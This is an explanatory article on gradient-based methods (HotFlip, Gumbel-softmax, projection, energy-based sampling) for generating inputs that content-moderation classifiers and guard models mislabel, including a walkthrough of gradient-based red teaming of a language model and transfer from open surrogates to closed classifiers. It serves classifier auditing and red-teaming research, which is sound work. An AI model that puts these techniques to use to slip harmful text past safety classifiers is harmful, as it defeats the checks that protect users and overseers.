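# Gradient-Based Generation of Test Inputs for Black-Box Content-Moderation Classifiers

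## What is a content-moderation classifier, and what counts as a test of one?

A content-moderation classifier is a model that assigns a text a harm score or a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". News sites and social platforms use these classifiers to screen comments, and chatbot companies use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Perspective API, a free classifier service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026).

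Developers train most of these models on labelled examples, and the models err on texts unlike those examples. People can look for these errors by writing test texts or by having a program search for them. Gradient-based generation automates the search by using the classifier's internals to calculate which change to a text would move its score most. The basic method needs the classifier's weights, the numbers set during training. Most outsiders with a reason to test a classifier do not have its weights, so for them it is a black box that returns a score or a label, and sometimes nothing.

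### From text to label

Take the harmless sentence "The soup was dreadful". A program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each token: a vector, meaning a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that represents the token inside the model. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, so "dreadful" lies closer to "awful" than to "Tuesday". The layers of the network mix these vectors until a single vector, h, stands for the whole text. In a simple classifier the last layer turns h into a score s:

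s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w and b are weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every step after the lookup is smooth, so a small change in the embeddings makes a small change in s. The label, however, jumps from harmless to harmful when s reaches a threshold t, which someone has to choose. If the soup sentence scores 0.31, it is harmless at a threshold of 0.5 and harmful at 0.3, even though the model is the same.

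The decision boundary is the set of points where the score equals t. For t = 0.5, it lies where w · h + b is 0, and for t = 0.7, where w · h + b is about 0.85. Real texts are points on either side of the boundary, and two that a reader would hardly tell apart can lie on opposite sides. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), the classifier changed its label for a harmless complaint that the US immigration system is full of absurdities from non-toxic to toxic when "USA" became "us".

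When a classifier generates words, its score is usually the probability that its first output token is "unsafe", and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Microsoft's catalogue page for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes this method.

A tester can use a score such as Perspective's to rank texts and to see whether a change moved one towards the boundary, but it is a poor measure of how harmful a text is. A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the text is harmful. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real comment section, and researchers then applied thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the choice, as Hartmann and colleagues document. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, a comparison of 19 moderation models, likewise found no clear evidence that first-token probabilities are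 calibrated.

### Small classifiers and guard models

The older design is a small language model that developers fine-tune (train further) on labelled texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga built four of these from BERT and RoBERTa, two general-purpose text models with 110 and 125 million parameters. They trained each on 50,000 texts, either Wikipedia comments collected by Jigsaw or machine-written statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset. Such a model is trained only on the labels, not on a written policy, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training.

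A guard model is a content-moderation classifier, usually built from a language model, that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard. The prompt format in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires the model to output "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Newer guard models include Granite Guardian 4.1, presented in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, which adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes another, from June 2026, which adapts Google's small Gemma 3 model and accepts a custom policy.

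Some guard models reason through a written policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a policy and a text together and generate a chain of reasoning, then a conclusion. Because the policy is part of the input, it is easy to change. But the generated reasoning comes between the input and the verdict, so no single smooth function connects them, which makes gradient-based methods harder to use.

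Small classifiers are still used alongside larger models. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, which are slow and costly to run on all content. In some domains, the company uses small classifiers to select content for a larger reasoning model to review. In that setup, the larger model never receives harmful text that the small classifier misses, so testing only the larger model would not reveal the error.

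### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier can pass harmful text as harmless, which is missed harm, or mark harmless text as harmful, which is over-flagging. Suppose human judges and a classifier label the same 1,000 comments (the numbers are invented):

| | Judges: harmful | Judges: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: harmful | 60 | 46 (over-flagging) | 106 |
| Classifier: harmless | 20 (missed harm) | 874 | 894 |
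| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 46 out of 920, or 5%. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the classifier misses fewer harmful texts but flags more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", gives users coarse control over this tradeoff because they can count those texts as safe or unsafe. Judging a classifier requires both rates, since one that flags every text has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

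Perspective made both kinds of error systematically. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also list studies in which it flagged replies that argued against hate but missed hateful texts whose meaning depends on background knowledge. Among the 19 models that Kang and colleagues compared, missing harm was the more common tendency. Llama Guard 4 caught 60.3% of the harmful texts for online communities but only 3.4% of those for the GDPR, the European data-protection law. Some of these apparent misses reflect disagreement about what counts as harm. Language models wrote the test texts to break rules taken from official policies, and a guard model's maker may never have meant it to enforce data-protection law.

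### Why held-out accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually report performance on held-out data, which are labelled texts from the same source as the training data, set aside before training. The first problem is that accuracy on these texts can look high just because few of them are toxic. In the table above, the classifier is right on 93.4% of comments, but a program that called every comment harmless would be right on 92%. In real data, Furniturewala and Zubiaga's classifiers reached 93 to 95% accuracy on Wikipedia comments in their natural mix, of which 7.9% were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 92%. On a set where half the comments were toxic, the two classifiers trained on those Wikipedia comments were right on 78% and 80%.

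Balancing the set does not help with rare texts. If one text in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a held-out set of 10,000 will contain about one example, and failing on every such text will lower a classifier's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. At Perspective's peak volume, the same failure would have occurred 50,000 times a day.

Deliberately altered text is a harder case, because whoever alters it is searching for texts the classifier gets wrong instead of drawing them at random, and average accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't limit how many such texts exist. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used full access to the weights to search for small word substitutions that would change the label. The search succeeded on 32.6% of texts for their most resistant classifier and 69.1% for their least resistant. They also report accuracy below 0.3% on the altered texts, but this figure is less useful because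 it appears to cover only texts on which the search had already succeeded. Both measures assume that the altered texts still deserve their original labels. Guard models have the same weakness to some degree. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 of them and found that simple alterations defeated most.

Published results also become dated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), an information sheet on the company's moderation model, dates from June 2026 but reports tests from September 2024. Its results by category range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). This measure summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how often the model errs at the one a customer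 uses.

### Gradients and the four levels of access

A gradient lists, for each numerical input to a calculation, how fast the result would rise or fall if that input increased very slightly. Changing all the inputs slightly in proportion to the gradient raises the result faster than any other change of the same size, and the opposite change lowers it fastest.

Suppose a token had an embedding of only two numbers, x and y, and the quantity inside σ were 2x − y. Its gradient would be (2, −1), so adding 0.1 to x would raise the result by 0.2, and adding 0.1 to y would lower it by 0.1. For a real classifier, a computer works backwards through every layer to get the same kind of list for every token's embedding. This calculation requires the classifier's weights, which is why access to them matters so much.

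| Access | What the tester sees | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Weights and gradients, and so every score | The developer, or anyone with a copy of an open model |
| Score | The numerical score of each submitted text | Customers and auditors of a service that returns scores |
| Label | Only the final label | Customers and auditors of a service that returns verdicts |
| None | No output while generating the test | An outsider who prepares a test before anyone grants access |

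"Black-box" covers every row except the top one. An outside auditor, a customer or a regulator usually has a score or a label, depending on the service. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. It is free but rate-limited, so a tester also has a query budget, a maximum number of texts to submit. When Kang and colleagues ran their comparison in 2025, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail exposed no explicit scores, so the team used labels for all 19 models.

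The same model can be available at two levels of access. Anyone who downloads Llama Guard has full access to it, but a developer who runs it through the software wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *llama guard* gets a verdict and a list of categories, with the score field left empty. If a company lets an auditor in only through such a wrapper, the auditor has label access to a model whose weights are public, so it is worth asking which model the wrapper uses.

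A tester's access to a classifier can also change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns customers that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Perspective is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. From January, testers will have no access to Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million existing texts, an archive that will help historians of the tool but cannot score newly generated text.

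### The classifier as target and as judge

Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by their use of Perspective, 83 evaluated it. The other 140 used it as a tool to measure online discourse, filter training data for language models, or grade those models' output.

The same result means different things depending on whether the classifier is the judge or the system being tested. If a language model writes "I am a gay man" and the classifier scores the sentence as toxic, a researcher using the classifier as judge records a toxic output from the language model, while a researcher testing the classifier records a case of over-flagging. A search for high-scoring outputs will find both real harm and the classifier's mistakes, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

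Another problem is that a classifier can change between tests. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for language models, with a later version of Perspective. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models had not changed.

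A test input is a text generated to find out whether the classifier errs on it. Its correct label should come from careful human judges who have not seen the classifier's output. Researchers graded some classifiers against Perspective after those classifiers had been trained on its scores, which hid any errors they shared with it. The tester also needs to record the version and threshold that produced the classifier's output. If the classifier's label differs from the judges' label, the input is a valid failure. When the judges disagree with each other, as they often do over insults and reclaimed slurs, there may be no single correct label to test the classifier against.

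## How can a gradient guide a search over words?

A gradient shows how to change an embedding slightly, but a tester can submit only real tokens, whose embeddings have gaps between them. In "The soup was dreadful", a small step away from the embedding of "dreadful" might lower the classifier's score a little, but the resulting vector wouldn't match any word the tester could submit.

Trying every alternative is practical for one token at most. Vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, according to *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), a paper on recovering a language model's input from its output. At that size, changing two given tokens together allows ten billion combinations, and each needs its own forward pass (a full run of the model on one text).

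Researchers use gradients to narrow this search in three ways. They rank swaps of one token for another, adjust a probability distribution over tokens, or move an embedding freely and then replace it with the nearest token's embedding. In each case they minimise an objective U, a number that is low for the texts they want. A tester looking for missed harm could start from a text that people judge harmful and use the classifier's harm score as U.

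### Ranking token swaps

Suppose the current token has the embedding e_a and a candidate replacement has the embedding e_b. The gradient gives an estimate of what the swap would do:

change in U ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇U

Here ∇U is the gradient of U with respect to the embedding at that position, calculated for the current text. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes that U keeps the same slope from the old token to the new one.

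*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of choosing swaps for text classifiers. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and estimating the effect of each candidate swap then takes only a multiplication. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, calculating the exact effect of every possible single swap would take two million forward passes. To find several swaps that work together, *HotFlip* uses beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts after each swap and recalculates the gradient for each.

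The test used a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the search made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on altered ones.

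Whole words proved much harder to swap than letters, because a reader can usually see past a wrong letter, but replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore swapped only words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left very common words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label for a scathing review. *OutFlip* (2021) applies similar rules to generate requests that fall outside every category a dialogue system recognizes.

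Researchers still use this estimate. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to work out how much each token of an answer contributed to a reward, with one backward pass instead of a forward pass per token. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to select the word changes that would most reduce what another model could learn from a text.

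### When the best-ranked swap is the worst

The estimate can fail badly even in one dimension. Suppose each embedding is a single number x and the objective is U(x) = (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. The current token is at 0, where U is 1 and the gradient is −2, and three candidates are at 0.5, 1 and 3.

| Candidate | Estimated change in U | True change in U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
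| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 |

The estimate ranks the candidate at 3 first, although it is the only one that makes things worse. For a jump of length d, the true change is −2d + d², and the estimate leaves out the d². The error is therefore 0.25 for the nearest candidate and 9 for the farthest. The estimated gain also grows with distance, so among tokens in a promising direction the method favours the farthest, where the estimate is least reliable.

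One remedy that takes little compute is to use the ranking only to choose a shortlist, then calculate U exactly for the tokens on it. With a shortlist of two, the search runs a forward pass on the candidates at 3 and 1 and picks the one at 1. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from the estimated gain. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) does this in one of its samplers.

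Only experiments can show how closely real models resemble this toy example. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction inside the model that responds to some pattern in the input. For 50 features, they drew candidate swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked best and checked which ones helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over those ranks, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked part contained more helpful swaps.

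The gradient is useful for discarding most of the vocabulary but much less useful for choosing the best of the remaining tokens. It also ranked some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, near the bottom. Cardoso and colleagues' method starts from texts found by a gradient-free search, then makes half of its changes with gradient-ranked swaps and half with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It produced a stronger activation than gradient-ranked swaps alone on 70.4% of 486 features.

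The result of a search also depends on luck. On a set of harder features, repeated runs from the same starting text reached very different activations, with a median spread of a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. These features can depend on a single rare token, so a classifier's score may be easier to search. Even so, a tester should run such a search several times from different starting texts, and one failed run is weak evidence that a classifier has no failures.

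### Adjusting a distribution over tokens

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) search for a probability distribution over texts rather than a single text. For each position, they keep one adjustable number Θ_j per token j in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, and a text is generated by randomly drawing a token at every position. They adjust the numbers to make the average U of the drawn texts low.

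The draw itself blocks the gradient. If Θ_j increases very slightly, the drawn token usually stays the same, and occasionally it jumps to a different one, so there is no slope to follow. Guo and colleagues replace the draw with a smooth imitation known as the Gumbel-softmax:

w_j = exp((Θ_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_v + g_v) / T)

e = Σ_j w_j e_j

Each g_j is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Adding this noise and taking the token with the largest total is exactly equivalent to drawing a token from the softmax probabilities. The formula replaces the choice of a single token with weights w_j that add up to 1, and the model receives e, the weighted average of all the token embeddings. Because every step is smooth, the gradient can pass from U back to the numbers Θ_j.

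The temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. If three tokens have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.25 they are 98%, 2% and 0.03%, which is close to choosing a single token. Lower temperatures approximate that choice better, but they make the gradient erratic because most draws give almost no slope and a few give a very steep one.

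A soft mixture of tokens can score well even when the real tokens in it do not, as the toy objective shows. A mixture with a weight of 0.8 on the token at 0.5 and 0.2 on the token at 3 has an average embedding of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, where U is 0, a perfect result. But neither token is at 1. A tester who draws real tokens with those probabilities gets U = 0.25 four times out of five and U = 4 the rest of the time, for an average of 1, which is no better than the token they started with.

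For this reason Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 real texts from the optimised distribution and stop when the classifier mislabels one. They also add two terms to the optimisation objective. One is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability, which keeps it fluent, and the other is low when the text's embeddings stay close to those of the original, which is meant to preserve its meaning. Without the fluency term, the altered texts contained more nonsense words.

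On news topics, reviews and sentence pairs, the accuracy of three language models fell below 10% in almost every case. A BERT model's accuracy on news stories fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. Only software checked how close the altered texts stayed to the original meaning, so the meaning may have changed in some cases. In one published example, the classifier labels how a second sentence relates to one about official limits on pesticides. Changing "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" changed the label from contradiction to entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), and a careful reader might well agree with the new label.

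The method also has practical limits. It can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them, and a text of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs 2.5 million adjustable numbers. The language model that measures fluency must split text into the same tokens as the classifier. Turning the chosen tokens back into text can also change the classifier's input. For example, the search may choose the pieces "jui" and "cy", but a classifier that receives the word "juicy" may split it into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. They calculated their accuracy figures after splitting the text again, which is the right order for anyone who can submit only text.

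### Moving freely and returning to a token

The remaining approach lets the embedding go wherever the gradient leads and then projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest token embedding:

Proj(x) = the token embedding e for which the distance ‖x − e‖ is smallest

The timing of projection matters a good deal, because projecting after every step can stall the search. With the toy objective and tokens at 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, a search that starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.1 times the gradient first moves to 0.2. The nearest token is still the one at 0, so projection returns the search to 0, and every later step repeats this. Doubling the step size gets the search to 0.5, where it stalls for the same reason.

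Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, describe this stalling in earlier methods that projected after every step. Their own algorithm keeps a continuous point p that is never projected during the search. It calculates the gradient at the token nearest to p but applies the step to p itself:

p ← p − γ ∇U(Proj(p))

where γ is the step size. In the toy, with γ = 0.1, p moves from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.4. The nearest token is now the one at 0.5, where the gradient is −1, so p continues in smaller steps through 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.8. There the nearest token is the one at 1, the gradient is zero, and the search ends on the best token. Small steps accumulate in p until they are large enough to change the token.

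Projection looks more reliable in the toy example than it is in practice, because with this U the token nearest the minimum is always the best one. In a real network, a neighbouring token can behave quite differently. Wen and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using real tokens instead of free vectors, which match no token. They optimised three extra tokens to help GPT-2 Large, an older language model, sort news stories. With four training examples per topic, accuracy was 58.3% without the extra tokens, 74.2% with real tokens and 79.9% with free vectors. A failure that a tester finds with free vectors therefore comes from an input that no user could send, and some of these failures will disappear when the vectors are projected onto real tokens.

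*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) postpones the choice of token even further. Its algorithm optimises one position without any projection, then tests the nearest tokens one by one with a forward pass until one fits. Testing real tokens also guards against a weakness of using gradients alone. As Du and colleagues point out, the gradients at the token embeddings do not determine the objective's values there. Two objectives can have the same gradient at every token embedding but different best tokens, because they differ in the space between the embeddings.

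### Gradient-Based Red Teaming

In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) combined these parts into a search that passes through two models at once. Red teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. They wanted prompts that would lead a language model to write unsafe replies, and they used a content-moderation classifier to identify those replies. Both models were versions of Google's LaMDA with 2 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

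The search starts with a probability distribution over tokens at each of six prompt positions. The Gumbel-softmax turns these distributions into weighted mixtures of embeddings, which go into the language model. The model produces a four-token reply, and the Gumbel-softmax replaces the random draw at each step, so the reply is also a sequence of mixtures. The classifier receives the prompt and the reply and returns the probability that the reply is safe, which is the objective. Its gradient runs back through the classifier and every step of the reply to the prompt distributions, and the search updates only those distributions. The final prompt consists of the most probable token at each position.

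On its own, this search produces gibberish. One variant adds a fluency term that penalises prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Another trains a separate language model to write the prompts. A third hides the real prompt from the classifier, so the search can succeed only by changing the reply. Wichers and colleagues compared these with prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot, and with a reinforcement-learning method by Perez and colleagues (2022), which trains a prompt-writing model from the classifier's scores without using its gradient. They took 200 prompts from each source and used a second classifier, with 8 billion parameters, to score the replies. The first three columns give the share of prompts that were unique and drew a reply the classifier flagged.

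| Source of prompts | Search classifier, prompt and reply | Larger classifier, prompt and reply | Larger classifier, reply only | Coherence of prompts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 71% | 33% | 12% | 1.7 |
| With fluency term | 94% | 86% | 62% | 2.3 |
| Prompt hidden from classifier | 24% | 42% | 57% | 1.4 |
| Trained prompt writer | 22% | 20% | 19% | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 12% | 5.0 |
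| Written by people | 1% | 3% | 4% | not rated |

The fluency term made the prompts more coherent and also raised the success rate, perhaps because it made them more varied. They were still far less coherent than those from reinforcement learning, which were fluent but repetitive. The comparison with human-written prompts is weak because those prompts were not aimed at this model. The gradient methods were also tuned more than reinforcement learning. Each had 500 to 1,000 trials, most lasting a few minutes, while reinforcement learning had at most 40 combinations of settings, with each run taking two hours.

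A bigger problem is that a classifier judged the replies. With the basic search, the classifier used in the search flagged the replies to about 142 of the 200 prompts, while a larger one flagged about 66. The larger classifier therefore did not flag at least 76 of the replies that the first one flagged. Some of these were clearly harmless, such as strings of the code for a blank space. Wichers and colleagues also noticed that the search could trigger the classifier with an unsafe prompt even when the reply was harmless, which is why they hid the prompt.

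The variant with the hidden prompt did better on the larger classifier than on the one used in the search, which they take as a sign that it exploited the judge's errors least. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the search classifier's score is for text that includes the prompt, and the prompt was hidden from the classifier when this variant was optimised.

Language was another source of doubtful finds. The models were trained mainly on English, yet every prompt from the trained prompt writer was in German, as were 94% of the replies. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the classifier wrongly rated some German text as unsafe and that the search exploited this error. When they translated the replies into English before scoring them, this variant's rate on replies alone fell from 24% to 19%. When they removed German tokens from the vocabulary for the variant with the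 fluency term, its rate rose from 44% to 62%.

The larger classifier can't be used to determine which finds were actually unsafe. It belongs to the same family as the smaller one and may share its mistakes, and it missed an antisemitic symbol that Wichers and colleagues then counted as unsafe under their own rule. Two of them rated the prompts by hand, but the success rates for replies are based on classifiers. The gap between 71% and 33% is mostly noise as evidence about the language model, but someone testing the classifier can treat the finds behind it as possible cases of over-flagging.

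The method needs full access to both models, which must share a vocabulary because the classifier receives the reply as weights over tokens rather than as text. Someone testing a closed classifier could run the search on an open surrogate model and submit the finished texts to the closed one, but the gradient would reflect the surrogate's errors, which the closed classifier may not share.

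## How does an energy function describe the test inputs wanted?

The searches described so far lower an objective U until they reach a text that does well on it. The same U can also give every possible text a probability, so that a tester can draw many texts at random, the wanted ones most often. In this role U is an energy function: a number assigned to each text, lower for more wanted texts. Du and colleagues write the distribution as

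p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Here x is a text, and Z is the sum of exp(−U) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text becomes about 2.7 times as probable if its energy falls by 1, and about 22,000 times as probable if it falls by 10.

Nobody can calculate Z for texts of useful length. The experiments in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and generated 40 tokens at a time, so Z was a sum of 50,096^40 terms, or about 10^188. Fortunately, comparing two texts doesn't require Z, because it cancels:

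p(x) / p(y) = exp(U(y) − U(x))

Z is also the same for every text, so it has no effect on the gradient. Samplers rely on these two facts. The drawback is that a tester learns only how probable one text is relative to another, not the absolute probability of either.

### The terms of the energy

A tester can build U by adding up terms, one for each property that the texts should have:

U(x) = U_fluency(x) + v · U_closeness(x) + w · U_classifier(x)

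The weights v and w set how much each property counts. Adding energies is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a very bad value on any one term can rule out a text. In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) built energies this way from ready-made models, without further training the language model.

The fluency term is usually −log p_LM(x), where p_LM(x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text x. A text with a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a fluency energy of 10. Each additional token adds to the energy, so the term favours short texts unless the tester fixes the length. Without a fluency term, most of the texts will be gibberish, because almost all strings of tokens are. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) draws token sequences from a constraint alone, but uses them only to guide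 a language model that generates the actual text, because the sequences may not be fluent.

Fluency scores also depend on which model computes them. Mireshghallah and colleagues used BERT in their energy function. BERT scored their texts as more fluent than the texts of a rival method built on GPT-2, while GPT-2 scored the rival's texts as more fluent. Human raters chose the BERT-guided text in 71% of comparisons for 12-token texts but 47% for 50-token texts.

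The closeness term keeps the text near a seed, a starting text whose correct label the tester knows. The simplest version is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where the two texts have different tokens. Mireshghallah and colleagues also used BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. To keep texts on a topic without a seed, they subtracted the number of topic words from the energy.

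The closeness term is especially important in a search for harmful texts that the classifier misses. Without it, the classifier term favours any text with a low harm score, and the easiest fluent texts to find are harmless ones, such as "The soup was lovely". Their low scores are correct, so the tester learns nothing. Keeping the text close to a seed that people judge harmful makes it more likely that a low score is a mistake.

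A small distance doesn't guarantee an unchanged meaning, as the earlier swap of "good" for "bad" showed. When the sampler in *Mix and Match* reversed the sentiment of customer reviews, it turned praise for a shop into a complaint by changing two words. The weights also set the trade-off between properties. When the classifier term had the larger weight, the sampler changed 2.8 words per review on average, and a separate classifier detected the intended sentiment in 90% of the results. With more weight on closeness, those figures fell to 1.8 words and 83%.

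The classifier term favors inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If s(x) is the harm score, a tester looking for missed harm can use −log(1 − s(x)), which is close to 0 when the classifier scores the text as almost certainly harmless. A tester looking for over-flagging uses −log s(x) with a harmless seed. Without a classifier term, the tester gets ordinary variations on the seed, which don't make rare failures any more likely to appear.

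To study the decision boundary itself, a tester can favour scores near a threshold t:

U_classifier(x) = (s(x) − t)² / 2d²

*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a term of this kind, with a width d of 0.05, to test image classifiers. With the same width and t = 0.5, a text with a score of 0.6 has a classifier energy of 2, which makes it 14% as probable as an equally fluent text with a score of exactly 0.5. At a score of 0.8 the energy is 18, and the text will practically never appear. Without the width, only a score of exactly 0.5 would be acceptable, so every other input would have probability zero, and no gradient would lead from it towards the boundary.

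Booth and colleagues multiply this term by the probability of the image under a model of realistic images, which serves the same purpose as the fluency term. Without it, a search could alter any picture until the classifier rated it equally likely to be a corgi or a loaf of bread, but the result would not resemble the images the classifier receives in use. The method also shows where a boundary has no realistic inputs near it. It found handwritten digits that the classifier rated about equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, but none that were similarly ambiguous between a 0 and a 7.

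### How the weight decides what the test finds

Suppose only three texts exist and the energy function has no closeness term. Text A has a fluency energy of 10 and a classifier energy of 4. Text B has energies of 12 and 1, and text C, which is nonsense, has energies of 25 and 0. The classifier term has weight w.

| w | Energy of A | Energy of B | Energy of C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
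|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 25 | 88% | 12% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 25 | 27% | 73% | below 0.001% |
| 10 | 50 | 22 | 25 | near 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 90 | 32 | 25 | near 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If the classifier term is −log(1 − s), the harm scores are 0.98 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags A and passes the other two. It is right to pass C, which is meaningless, so only B could be a case of missed harm, and only if people judge it harmful. With a weight of 1 or 10, most samples are B. With a weight of 20, a tester would collect mostly nonsense that the classifier labels correctly.

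C overtakes B abruptly at a weight of 13, with its share rising from 27% at a weight of 12 to 73% at 14. In a real test, the tester does not know this crossover weight in advance, because it depends on texts they have not yet seen.

A weight of 1 multiplies the language model's probability for a text by 1 − s, the classifier's probability that the text is harmless. If the scores were true probabilities, the result would be the language model's distribution restricted to harmless text. A weight of 20 multiplies by (1 − s)^20, as if twenty independent classifiers had all classified the text as harmless. But classifier scores are often poorly calibrated, so the tester has to check even a weight of 1 by reading samples.

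The toy example also makes small weights look better than they are, because it contains only one nonsense text. Suppose there were a million texts with the same energies as C. At a weight of 1, each would still be very improbable, but together they would make up 82% of the samples. Real vocabularies allow far more nonsense texts than fluent ones, so the fluency term has to outweigh both the classifier term and the number of nonsense texts.

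Experiments show the same conflict. Pynadath and Zhang report that tuning the weights takes exhaustive effort and can still leave the texts below the desired standard. In one of their tasks, which required a given keyword, an earlier sampler called MuCoLa included the keyword every time, but its texts had a perplexity of 475. Perplexity is the exponential of the average fluency energy per token, so lower is more fluent. Pynadath and Zhang's method included the keyword in 99% of texts, with a perplexity of 23. They attribute the earlier methods' poor balance mainly to how those methods move through embedding space, so a bad result does not prove that the weights were wrong.

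### Why draw samples instead of finding the best text

The text with the lowest energy is often odd. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost nobody will ever toss it. Language models are similar. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled 25-token texts from a small GPT-2 model in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*. Texts with an average fluency energy below 2 per token repeated words, and those above 5 were hard to understand, so they had people rate only texts between 2 and 4. A tester who minimises the fluency term as far as possible will get repetitive text.

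Sampling also produces more varied test inputs than minimising U. In the toy example with a weight of 1, minimising U always returns B, while 100 samples would contain about 27 copies of A. With real texts, a developer deciding what to fix can use samples to find out whether a classifier fails on one peculiar phrase or on a whole way of writing.

A tester can also use the samples to estimate how common failures are, but must correct for the classifier term, which deliberately raises the share of failures. At a weight of 1, B makes up 73% of samples but only 12% of what the language model would write unprompted. The tester can correct for this by counting each sample in proportion to exp(w · U_classifier(x)), which is 2.7 for B and 54.6 for A. This returns B's share from 73% to 12% and A's from 27% to 88%. The correction works only if the sampler draws from p(x), and it becomes unreliable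 at high weights, where texts like A almost never appear.

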